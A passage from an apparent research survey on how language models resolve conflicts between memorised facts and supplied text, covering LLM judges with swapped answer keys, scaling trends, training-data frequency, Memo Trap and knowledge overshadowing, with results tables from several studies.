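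Models that read images can make a related error with spelling. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled letters in page images and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. Of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on scrambled English words, 24% restored the normal spelling, as in "problem" for "prbolem". It made errors on only 3.4% of those words, so it restored the normal spelling of less than 1% of them. Gemini-3-Flash never did this. These errors come from knowledge of how words look rather than from a remembered fact, but in both cases the model silently corrects its input.

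### Judges that overrule the answer key

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. The grading model, called the judge, gets a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the two answers match. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a different answer and tested 13 judges. In one case, the reference was "Lando Norris" and the candidate answer named him, but the judge marked it incorrect.

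For every question, each judge graded two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. It graded both answers against each reference. A judge that follows the reference should score 100% with either one. A judge that ignored the reference and graded from a correct memory would score 100% with the original and 0% with the swapped one. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of five judges on SciQ, a set of science questions. The random swaps use another answer of the same type from the dataset, and the plausible swaps use a sensible wrong answer written by GPT-5.

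| Judge | Random swap: original → swapped reference | Plausible swap: original → swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2%, which is lower than it would have scored by rejecting every answer. To score that low, it must have accepted the original answer, against the reference in its prompt, in at least 27.6% of cases. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, which doesn't fit Lee, Hwang and colleagues' statement that all the judges lose substantial accuracy. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also lost far less than the ordinary version.

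Another test supports memory as the explanation. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly on its own and used its wrong answer as the new reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with the old and new references, so the judges could follow a changed reference when it agreed with their memory. The comparison is imperfect because a judge's own wrong answer is usually more plausible than a random swap, and the results for plausible swaps show that plausibility also matters.

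On SciQ with random swaps, a more direct instruction only partly reduced GPT-4o's loss, from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

When someone updates an answer key, the judge may keep marking by the old one, and models would then lose points for having current knowledge. However, the judges were least affected on fast-changing facts, whose keys most often need updating.

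### How faithful current models are to supplied text

Kochelka and colleagues scored nine open-weight models on the database records mentioned earlier. They built the records from local Czech and Slovak facts and made two altered versions. One swapped in other real names, dates and places, which made the record false, and the other swapped in invented ones. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language of eastern Germany. Another model, Kimi K3, rated each text from 1 to 5 for how faithful it was to its record. The researchers chose Kimi K3 after comparing the ratings of five candidate models with their own. Separately, they asked each model to classify the records as true, false or invented, a task on which guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

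| Model | Mean faithfulness (1–5) | Records classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.96 | 54.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.94 | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.90 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.84 | 47.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.77 | 48.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.46 | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.12 | 36.2% |
| Tiny Aya 3.35B | 3.66 | 33.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.49 | 35.3% |

False records lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points on average, and invented ones lowered it by 0.03. No model can remember the true version of an invented fact, so more than half of the penalty for false records may come from something other than memory, such as the difficulty of writing about unusual combinations of names. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, which agreed less well with the human ratings, would have raised the estimated penalty for false records to 0.18 and made the conflict look three to four times as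 strong.

These models often didn't know the facts, because the researchers chose obscure local knowledge. Even the best model classified only 54.2% of the records correctly, so many of the false ones contradicted nothing in its memory. But the two largest models were almost as faithful to records they had themselves classified as false (4.92) as to those they had classified as true (4.94), which suggests that large current models can restate a record they take to be wrong. The result is weaker evidence about answering questions, where the model has more freedom.

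FACTS Grounding tests longer answers based on supplied documents. According to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, the documents are up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long and come from fields such as medicine, law and finance. The scoring first disqualifies responses that don't address the request, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by writing almost nothing. Three judge models then decide separately whether each remaining response is fully grounded in the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports separate scores for grounding and for answering from memory, along with an average that also includes scores for search and images. The separate scores are more useful than the average for studying over-reliance, but a low grounding score doesn't show whether memory caused the errors.

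### How much of hallucination memory can explain

Over-reliance on memory is one cause of hallucination, but at least three others produce errors that look much the same.

A model may hallucinate because it does not know the fact. If someone asks for an obscure date without supplying any text and the model makes one up, there was no text for it to ignore in favour of its memory. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that *Thomson* also describes, tests only this situation.

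The model may misread or mishandle the text, as often happened when Longpre and colleagues tested a model that copies its answers from the text. The three smallest models that Kochelka and colleagues tested averaged 4.70 for faithfulness in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian. That gap comes mainly from the models' weak command of Upper Sorbian, and it is much larger than the 0.05-point effect of false records.

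Training may also reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that tests which count only correct answers favour a model that guesses over one that says it doesn't know. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while one that answers "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing can combine with over-reliance on memory, for example when a document lacks the answer and the model gives a half-remembered one instead of saying so.

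Asking the model the same question closed-book, meaning without the text, helps to tell these causes apart. If the closed-book answer matches the unsupported one, memory is a likely source. If the closed-book answer changes each time the model is asked, guessing is more likely. Neither check is conclusive, since a model can misread a passage and happen to arrive at its memorised answer.

None of these studies measures what share of all hallucinations comes from over-reliance on memory, but two allow rough estimates for their own tests. In the random-premise test, GPT-3.5 wrongly affirmed 41.3% of attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others. If memory caused the whole difference, it accounts for about 54% of the errors on attested hypotheses. The same calculation gives 47% for LLaMA-65B and 50% for PaLM-540B. These models are old, though, and the test deliberately removes the support for the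 hypothesis.

The figure is much lower for the database records. The nine models averaged 4.44 out of 5 on false records, a shortfall of 0.56 points. The 0.05-point penalty for being false is about 9% of that shortfall, and the amount by which it exceeds the penalty for invented records is about 3%. This estimate is probably too low because the facts are obscure.

In everyday use, the share of errors caused by over-reliance on memory also depends on how often the text and the model's memory disagree, which Augenstein found to be rare. Over-reliance therefore likely explains a small part of the errors in an ordinary document system, and a larger part where the text is newer than the model or contains mistakes that the model has to preserve.

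## Do larger models rely more on memory?

A larger model can hold more facts in its weights, so a supplied text can contradict more of what it has memorised. But it is usually also better at reading, which should make it easier to take the answer from the text. Researchers have found evidence of both effects. In the 2021 substitution tests, memorised answers became much more common as model size increased, but those models had been fine-tuned on the same or similar questions. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a much wider test on models without that fine-tuning.

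### Thirty-one models and one false sentence

Their study repeats and extends an experiment that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick published in 2023. Each prompt puts a false statement directly before a question about the same fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Here "Warsaw" is the memorised answer and "London" is the context answer. The researchers let each model write up to ten tokens and searched the reply for either name.

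Pairing 218 countries with the capitals of other countries produced 47,299 such prompts. Another 1,928 prompts covered five more kinds of fact: athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders, and official languages.

The 31 models range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters and come from four families: OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. The Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families include both "base" models, trained only to predict the next word, and post-trained versions.

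The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the models' ranking by size with their ranking by memorised answers. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all 31 models, the correlation was 0.53, a moderate link.

The link between model size and memorised answers varied between families. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it was 0.85 for Qwen3-Base, 0.72 for post-trained Qwen3 and 0.50 for Pythia. It was 0.20 for GPT-2, but that average covers only three kinds of fact, because no GPT-2 model ever gave the memorised answer on the other three. For Pythia on company headquarters it was −0.56, so the larger models tended to give fewer memorised answers. This may not mean much, because the 31 models gave the memorised headquarters only 7% of the time on average, and a few answers could change how the models rank.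 The Ministral-3 figures are also weak evidence, because each version comes in only three sizes, and three models can easily fall in order of size by chance.

The rates behind the correlations are more informative. The table gives the share of memorised answers on the capitals, calculated from the published results.

| Models | Memorised answers on capitals, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M: 5%, 355M: 7%, 774M: 13%, 1.5B: 31% |
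| Pythia | 160M: 3%, 410M: 10%, 1B: 15%, 1.4B: 39%, 2.8B: 64%, 6.9B: 34%, 12B: 44% |
| Qwen3-Base | 0.6B: 14%, 1.7B: 13%, 4B: 21%, 8B: 23%, 14B: 28% |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.6B: 3%, 1.7B: 4%, 4B: 12%, 8B: 29%, 14B: 1%, 32B: 12% |
| Ministral-3 Base | 3B: 30%, 8B: 43%, 14B: 67% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | 3B: 87%, 8B: 88%, 14B: 89% |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | 3B: 8%, 8B: 30%, 14B: 60% |

Pythia models give the memorised capital most often at 2.8 billion parameters, while the rate for post-trained Qwen3 rises to 29% at 8 billion and falls to 1% at 14 billion. Rates differ even more between model families. A Ministral-3 Instruct model with 3 billion parameters gave the memorised capital 87% of the time, compared with 12% for a Qwen3 model ten times its size. Size is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular model will rely on memory, especially as post-training and the wording of the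 question can each shift these rates by tens of percentage points.

### Knowing a fact and holding on to it

Small models also often haven't memorised the fact, as with the book authors, so the correlation doesn't necessarily show a preference for memory over the prompt. To see how much this mattered, Fouilhé and colleagues also had each model complete sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is" with no false statement in front. Across the six kinds of fact, recall rose from 13% to 53% between the smallest and largest Pythia models, and from 28% to 64% in Qwen3-Base. Ministral-3 Base reached 78%.

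An invented example shows how this can mislead. Let K be the share of facts a model knows, and D the share of those known facts on which it keeps its memorised answer when the text contradicts it. If it never produces the right answer to a fact it doesn't know, its overall share of memorised answers is

M = K × D

A small model that has memorised 20% of the facts, and repeats half of those when the context contradicts them, gives memorised answers to 20% × 50% = 10% of questions. A large model that has memorised 80% and repeats a quarter of those gives memorised answers to 80% × 25% = 20%. The large model appears to rely on memory twice as much, but it is half as likely to do so for any fact it has memorised.

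Small models' missing knowledge probably accounts for a good part of the measured size effect. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so missing facts can't explain much there, and the correlation with size was only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.81 for the other four kinds of fact, which include the book authors and company founders that small models mostly could not name.

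The largest Pythia model also gave the context answer more often than the smallest, 81% of the time against 71% over all six kinds of fact, although it could recall about four times as many of the facts. Memorised answers can make up at most the remaining 19%, so the largest model gave the memorised answer for no more than about 36% of the facts it could recall.

But missing facts don't fully explain the effect of size. Ministral-3 Base gave the memorised capital in 30% of answers at 3 billion parameters and 67% at 14 billion, even though models in that range already knew most capitals. In that family, greater size does seem to have made models rely more often on facts they knew.

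The obvious correction is to test each model only on facts it knows, which measures D directly, but this can still understate the larger model's reliance on memory. The facts that only the larger model knows are likely to be obscure and weakly held, so they lower its average. For example, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that models kept closely to memory on world capitals but were more flexible on Olympic winners, which they knew less surely, although larger models kept closer to memory overall. A fairer comparison would use only facts that both models know, ideally equally well.

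### Finishing a famous quotation wrongly

Much of the belief that larger models rely more on memory goes back to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks that larger models do worse on. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 entries. One of them, Memo Trap, has 936 items, such as an instruction to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy", where the familiar ending is "fonder". A model passes an item if it gives the requested ending a higher probability than the familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

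In most of the model families tested, accuracy fell steadily as models grew. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell at first, then partly recovered at the largest size. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports 54.6%, 33.5%, 31.0% and 40.2% at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the largest model still scored below chance (50%). On a related task, which redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, PaLM's accuracy fell with each increase in size, from 71.5% to 44.1%.

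McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, and so less on the prompt. But the known-fact problem applies here too. The smallest PaLM's 54.6% is about what a model would score if it neither knew the quotations nor followed the instruction. Some of the drop at 8 billion parameters may have occurred because PaLM had learned the quotations by that size.

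Newer models do better, but the trap still works on some of them. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) had six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters write the endings themselves, and on average 66.0% of the endings were the requested word. This is harder than choosing between two endings, because a model that writes freely has almost no chance of producing the requested word by luck.

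*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only quotations that the model completed correctly when nothing conflicted with them. Llama-3.1-8B gave these quotations their familiar ending about 67% of the time and the requested ending about 30%. That selection removes the known-fact problem and may partly explain why the result is so much worse than the 66.0% average.

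The same Llama model gave the memorised answer only 16% of the time on a set of short factual conflicts. Memo Trap tests verbatim memorisation, whereas those conflicts test knowledge of facts. A model that fails on Memo Trap won't necessarily fail on factual conflicts, so Memo Trap scores may not reliably predict how a model treats a document.

Reasoning before answering has mixed effects. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on Memo Trap the longer they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, but its performance stayed steady as the reasoning grew longer. These results concern reasoning length, so they don't show whether the old trend with model size still holds in current models.

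### What larger models do with a longer text

Part of the case that larger models make better use of the text they are given comes from *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2024). The researchers split 200 Wikipedia articles into single-fact sentences. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences about a subject, such as the Boeing 717 airliner, and asked for a description of it. Software checked whether each statement in the reply followed from the supplied sentences, and the researchers counted those that didn't as coming from memory.

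When the text had 30 or more sentences, about two-thirds of the average reply came from the text and one-third from memory. Model size made little difference. With 50 sentences, 72% of Llama 3 70B's statements came from the text, against 67% for the 8B version, while Mixtral 8x22B and the much smaller Mistral 7B were both at 69%. Only Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was much lower, at 49%.

The larger models made fewer false statements, which Tao and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger models use added text better. But the accuracy check covered only the statements from memory, so the larger models may have done better simply because they had memorised more. The supplied sentences also agreed with what the models had probably learned. The experiment therefore shows how models combine text and memory when the two don't conflict, but not which one models rely on when they do.

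Lee, Park and Lim tested this more directly by giving Qwen3 models the same questions with the original passage and with a passage in which the answer had been swapped for another, as in the 2021 tests. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a reply's words overlap with the answer in the passage.

| Qwen3 model | Original passage | Swapped passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 73.3 | 62.6 | 10.7 |
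| 4B | 74.5 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 8B | 83.2 | 67.7 | 15.5 |
| 14B | 82.5 | 67.9 | 14.6 |
| 32B | 83.7 | 65.8 | 17.9 |

Scores on swapped passages did not change steadily with size. The 32B model did slightly better than the 1.7B one and slightly worse than the 8B and 14B ones. The difference between original and swapped scores does tend to grow with size, because larger models improved more on the original passages, where memory and text agree and either could have helped. This suggests that a conflict between memory and text lowers larger models' scores somewhat more, even though the swapped-passage scores alone would suggest that size hardly matters. Model family again mattered more than size. On swapped passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.4 and Mistral-7B 36.4, both far below the smallest Qwen3 model.

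The length of the contradicting text may explain why these results look milder than the ones on capitals. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated their test with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens in place of the single false sentence. Qwen3-Base had shown the strongest link between size and reliance on memory. With the single sentence, it gave the context answer 89% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 40% at 14 billion. With the passage, the link practically disappeared, and the rates at those sizes were 95% and 96%.

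In some settings, the same family shows the opposite trend. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested Qwen3 base models with misleading context and found that most of its effect came from worked examples in the prompt. Larger models learned better from examples in general, and misleading examples also affected them more. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, and a series of examples sets a pattern to continue, whereas a single false sentence about Poland contradicts a memorised fact.

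*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a preceding text raised a word's raw score, which the model converts into a probability. When the text was a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the boost to "Munich" shrank from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. When the text was a random word, such as "Calculator", the boost to that word grew from 0.82 to 1.97 across the same models.

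Both trends follow a power law, E = a × N^b, where E is the boost, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For false statements, b is −0.33, so a model ten times as large shows about 47% of the boost (10^(−0.33)). For random words, b is 0.22, so the same increase in size multiplies the boost by about 1.7. In the Pythia models, the boost also shrank with size for false statements and grew for random words.

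Kukreja and colleagues describe the falling influence of false statements as better resistance to misinformation. That description is accurate for the test, but when the text is newer than the model, as in the World Cup example, the same resistance could make the model miss a correction.

Some tasks require a model to combine what it has memorised with the text it is given, and larger models aren't always better at this. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence about Albert Camus's favourite thing in a long document, then asked for the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. The model had to recall the author from memory and then find the sentence about him. Performance rose almost linearly with size in the Qwen2.5 family but barely improved in Llama-3.1, even at 70 billion parameters.

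### Above 32 billion parameters

Most of the evidence on size comes from open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Fouilhé and colleagues could test only open-weight models because they needed each model's probabilities, and they capped the size for practical reasons. Only one of their 31 models has more than 14 billion parameters. The power laws cover models only up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers also gave post-trained models raw text instead of the chat format they normally receive, and the ten-token limit on output left reasoning models no room to reason.

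*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how much less faithful models were to content that opposed their beliefs. The gap grew from 7.2 to 26.1 percentage points between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, and from 23.2 to 31.4 between the same sizes of Tulu-3. Claude Sonnet had the largest gap, at 32.3 points. The paper attributes the growth only partly to size. Larger models also detect conflicts more reliably, and their post-training has more strongly reinforced suppressing claims they disagree with, so the comparison does not separate the effect of memory from that of training.

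In Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence conflicts, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed the contradicting sentence. Their developers don't publish their sizes, but both are probably far larger than 32 billion parameters. If the trend on capitals had simply continued, they would have been among the models most likely to keep to their memorised answers. But they also differ from the open models in their training and prompts, so the result can't show that size no longer matters.

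## Are facts that appear often in training harder to override?

Facts that are common in training are often harder to override, but not in every model, and part of the apparent resistance arises because models know more of them. A model stores rare facts poorly, so without the text it would only be guessing. It stores common facts well, so a text that contradicts one may be less likely to change its answer. In the equation used earlier for model size, M = K × D, frequency raises K, the share of facts a model knows. It may also raise D, the share of known facts on which the model keeps its memorised answer. Only a rise in D means that common facts are harder to override.

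### What models know about rare subjects

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without giving them any documents. Software checked about 8,900 references, and each received a score that combined accuracy and relevance, with 1 as the maximum. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers used the number of scholarly works on a topic to estimate how often it appeared there. For 16 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average score for a topic roughly follows

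Q = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Size and frequency together explain about 60% of the variation in scores, so any single prediction can be far from the actual score.

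Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size (1.6 trillion parameters), had almost no correlation with frequency (0.02). The median correlation for the 38 models was 0.55. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, but this contrast probably exaggerates the effect of frequency on that model, because each score rests on about ten references and a topic with 32 works offers few to cite.

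Small models tended to fill the gaps with common names. Qwen3 8B produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and it used "Smith" in all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. These hallucinations come from missing knowledge, not from over-reliance on memory. If a user supplied a document on such a topic, the model would have little memorised knowledge that could conflict with it.

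### Capitals of common and rare countries

The best-known evidence on frequency and conflicts comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They used the false statements about capitals that Fouilhé and colleagues later reused. They mainly tested the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they could search all 210 million documents and count how often each country and city appeared. They then sorted the prompts into ten groups, from the rarest names to the most common.

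The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often Pythia gave its real capital instead of the false one. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the preference for memorised capitals appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries and spread to rarer ones as model size increased.

Models also accepted a false capital more readily when it was a rare city, such as Palikir in Micronesia, than when it was a common one, such as Beijing. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for people's names on familiar questions. The results may differ because each false capital is the real capital of another country. A strong association between Beijing and China could make a model less likely to accept Beijing as the capital of Poland, while its association between Palikir and Micronesia may be too weak to have the same effect.

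Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the frequency test on their 31 models. They estimated frequency from how often each country's name appears in web pages, Wikipedia and news. A model counted as following the pattern if the correlation between frequency and memorised answers was at least 0.3 and the rate of memorised answers was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen models met both conditions, seven showed the pattern more weakly, six showed no clear pattern, and one showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. The table gives the share of memorised answers for some of the models.

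| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Fifth tenth | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 37.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 5.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 31.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 31.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct-14B | 62.6% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Pythia-12B's rates rise steeply with frequency, and missing knowledge can't explain all of the rise. Models of its size could name at least 85% of the capitals when nothing contradicted them. Even if the capitals it couldn't name all belonged to the rarest countries, they would fill at most the rarest tenth and half of the next. It would then be able to name every capital in the third-rarest tenth, yet it gave the memorised answer there only 16.1% of the time. Frequency therefore seems to raise D as well as K in this model.

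The pattern disappears in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 models reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so even rare capitals may have appeared often enough in their training data for the models to store them firmly. Alternatively, the estimates of how common each name is may not match Qwen3's training data, which isn't public.

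Neither explanation is enough on its own, because most of the smaller Qwen3 models do show the pattern. Qwen3-Base-4B reportedly trained on as much data as the larger models, yet the estimated frequencies predicted its answers well, with a correlation of 0.68. A combination of plentiful data and a larger model fits the results better. Qwen3-Base-14B is the clearest case, because it gave memorised answers between 21% and 32% of the time in every group. Qwen3-14B is weaker evidence because it almost never gave the memorised capital in this test, so frequency could have little effect.

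Capitals also test only a narrow range of frequencies, because even a small country's capital appears in many atlases and lists, while the director of an obscure film may appear on only a few pages.

### Obscure and famous facts in current models

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on subjects with a wider range of popularity. The 450 questions come from PopQA, which was built from Wikidata, and most are about creative works. Jeripity Venkata divided them into three groups of 150 by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page: 27 to 373 for obscure subjects, 379 to 2,864 for the middle group, and 2,893 to 492,490 for famous ones. For example, the famous group includes a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the obscure group includes the same question about *Supercock*, a film by Gus Trikonis.

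Each model first answered every question without any added text. In the next test, a false sentence came before the question, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In another, the prompt was a conversation containing the question, the model's earlier answer as its reply, and a message saying that a new source contradicted that answer, followed by the false sentence and the question again. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

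| Model | Text alone: obscure | Text alone: famous | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: middle | After own answer: famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

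With the text alone, popularity made almost no difference except to Llama. After stating its own answer, Claude followed the text on 95.3% of obscure facts but only 71.7% of famous ones. GPT-5.5's rates were nearly the same as Claude's. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts as 94.6%, but its results show that figure for obscure ones.) Gemini's rate hardly differed between obscure and famous facts. Even on famous facts, three of the five models usually gave up their own answer for one false sentence, and Llama did so slightly more than half the time.

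DeepSeek's low rates partly reflect hedging. In the conversation test, it gave neither answer 25.5% of the time, compared with at most 5.9% for the other models. It adopted the false answer 53.4% of the time overall, so it kept its own only about 21% of the time.

The effect of the model's earlier answer also depended on how it was presented. In a version without a conversation, the prompt included a statement of what the model had said before. Claude then followed the text on 91.3% of famous facts and GPT-5.5 on 98.7%, much closer to their rates with the text alone. Llama's rate was 52.7%, about as low as in the conversation. A user's statement about an earlier answer evidently influences Claude and GPT-5.5 less than the answer itself.

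The model may keep its answer because it memorised the fact in training, or because its output tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Consistency alone would probably affect obscure and famous answers about equally, so the gap between them suggests that memorisation contributes.

The gap still mixes K with D. Without any text, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, Claude 52.0%, Llama 49.1%, Gemini 46.2% and DeepSeek 39.6%. Many of the answers the models gave up were therefore wrong guesses rather than facts, and this was probably more common on obscure subjects.

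Jeripity Venkata compares right and wrong answers only in the version where the prompt told the model its earlier answer. In that version, Llama adopted the false answer on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong by itself and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini also showed little resistance in that version, so we can't tell from it how much of the drop in the conversation test comes from facts the models knew.

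Models often fail to give a correct answer they know when the prompt contains false facts. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tested models on questions accompanied by short lists of Wikidata facts, some of which had been made false. On questions the models could answer correctly without the lists, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was still correct in 8.2% of the cases with false facts, and Llama-3.1-8B in 12.0%. Llama declined to answer in most cases and gave the false answer only about 20% of the time.

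The paper's own system first has the model write down its memorised knowledge about the supplied facts, then weighs those notes against the text. This raised the share of correct answers to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama. As in the conversation test, memory had more influence when the model had stated its knowledge first.

### When a common association displaces a rarer one

Frequency can also cause errors when the prompt doesn't directly contradict a memorised fact. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The strong association between North Korea and its leader outweighed the word "singer". The paper calls this knowledge overshadowing.

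It can occur when two kinds of statement share most of their wording but have different answers, and one kind is much more common in the training data. When the prompt matches the rarer kind, the model may ignore the few words that distinguish it and give the answer that belongs to the common kind. To measure this, the researchers calculate a relative hallucination rate,

R = HR / RR

HR is how often the model wrongly gives the common answer to the rarer prompt, and RR is how often it correctly gives that answer to the common prompt. R is HR divided by RR, so if a model gives the common answer to 45% of the rarer prompts and 90% of the common ones, R is 0.5.

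Zhang and colleagues then trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, which let them control exactly how often each kind of statement appeared. They changed one factor at a time and found three relations of the same form:

R = α log(P / P_c), R = β log(L / L_c), R = γ log(S / S_c)

- P is relative popularity, the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones.
- L is relative length, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it.
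- S is the size of the model.

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the prompt, so L is 7 / 1 = 7.

Because the relation is logarithmic, multiplying the popularity ratio by the same factor always adds the same amount to R. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 increases R by as much as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. The relation can't hold forever, because R can't keep growing, but it fitted the tested ratios of up to 100:1. The researchers also used it to predict the error rates of models that they fine-tuned on ordinary language, and the predictions differed from the actual rates by 8.0% on average.

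Overshadowing depends on the relative frequency of similar facts, so a fact doesn't have to be rare to be overshadowed. A fact that appears in a million documents can still overshadow a similar one that appears in ten thousand. A fact's frequency alone would not reveal this risk.

Overshadowing can make a model ignore something the prompt explicitly states. When a short question described putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of finding it alive. But when a longer version listed a dead cat among several other contents of the box, it answered 50%, as if this were the famous thought experiment, in which the cat goes in alive. The word "dead" was still there, but it made up a smaller part of the prompt. Memo Trap, the test with altered endings to famous quotations, is similar, since one requested word competes with a whole familiar sentence. The cat question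 is a single case, however, and doesn't show how often newer models make such errors.

Two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, while Smith and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on scholarly references and recalled less-cited papers. Llama 3.1 8B's correct references had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Both findings can be true if a larger model stores more rare facts but also has stronger common associations that displace some of them. However, the studies measure different things, and neither tests this explanation.

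### Confidence and change as predictors

Page views and word counts reflect public interest in a subject, so they are only an indirect guide to what a particular model has stored. The model's confidence in the answer it gives without a document is a more direct measure. In the ClashEval tests, Wu and colleagues found that models switched to the document's answer more often when they had assigned their own answer a low probability. This pattern appeared in all six kinds of question, from drug doses to Olympic records.

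A developer without access to these probabilities can estimate the model's confidence by asking it repeatedly. Pham Van and Tran have the model write down what it knows six times, five of them with random variation, and count how often each statement appears. A model's statements tend to vary more when it is guessing than when it knows the answer. The count therefore helps distinguish a missing memory from a weak one, which popularity can't do for a single fact.

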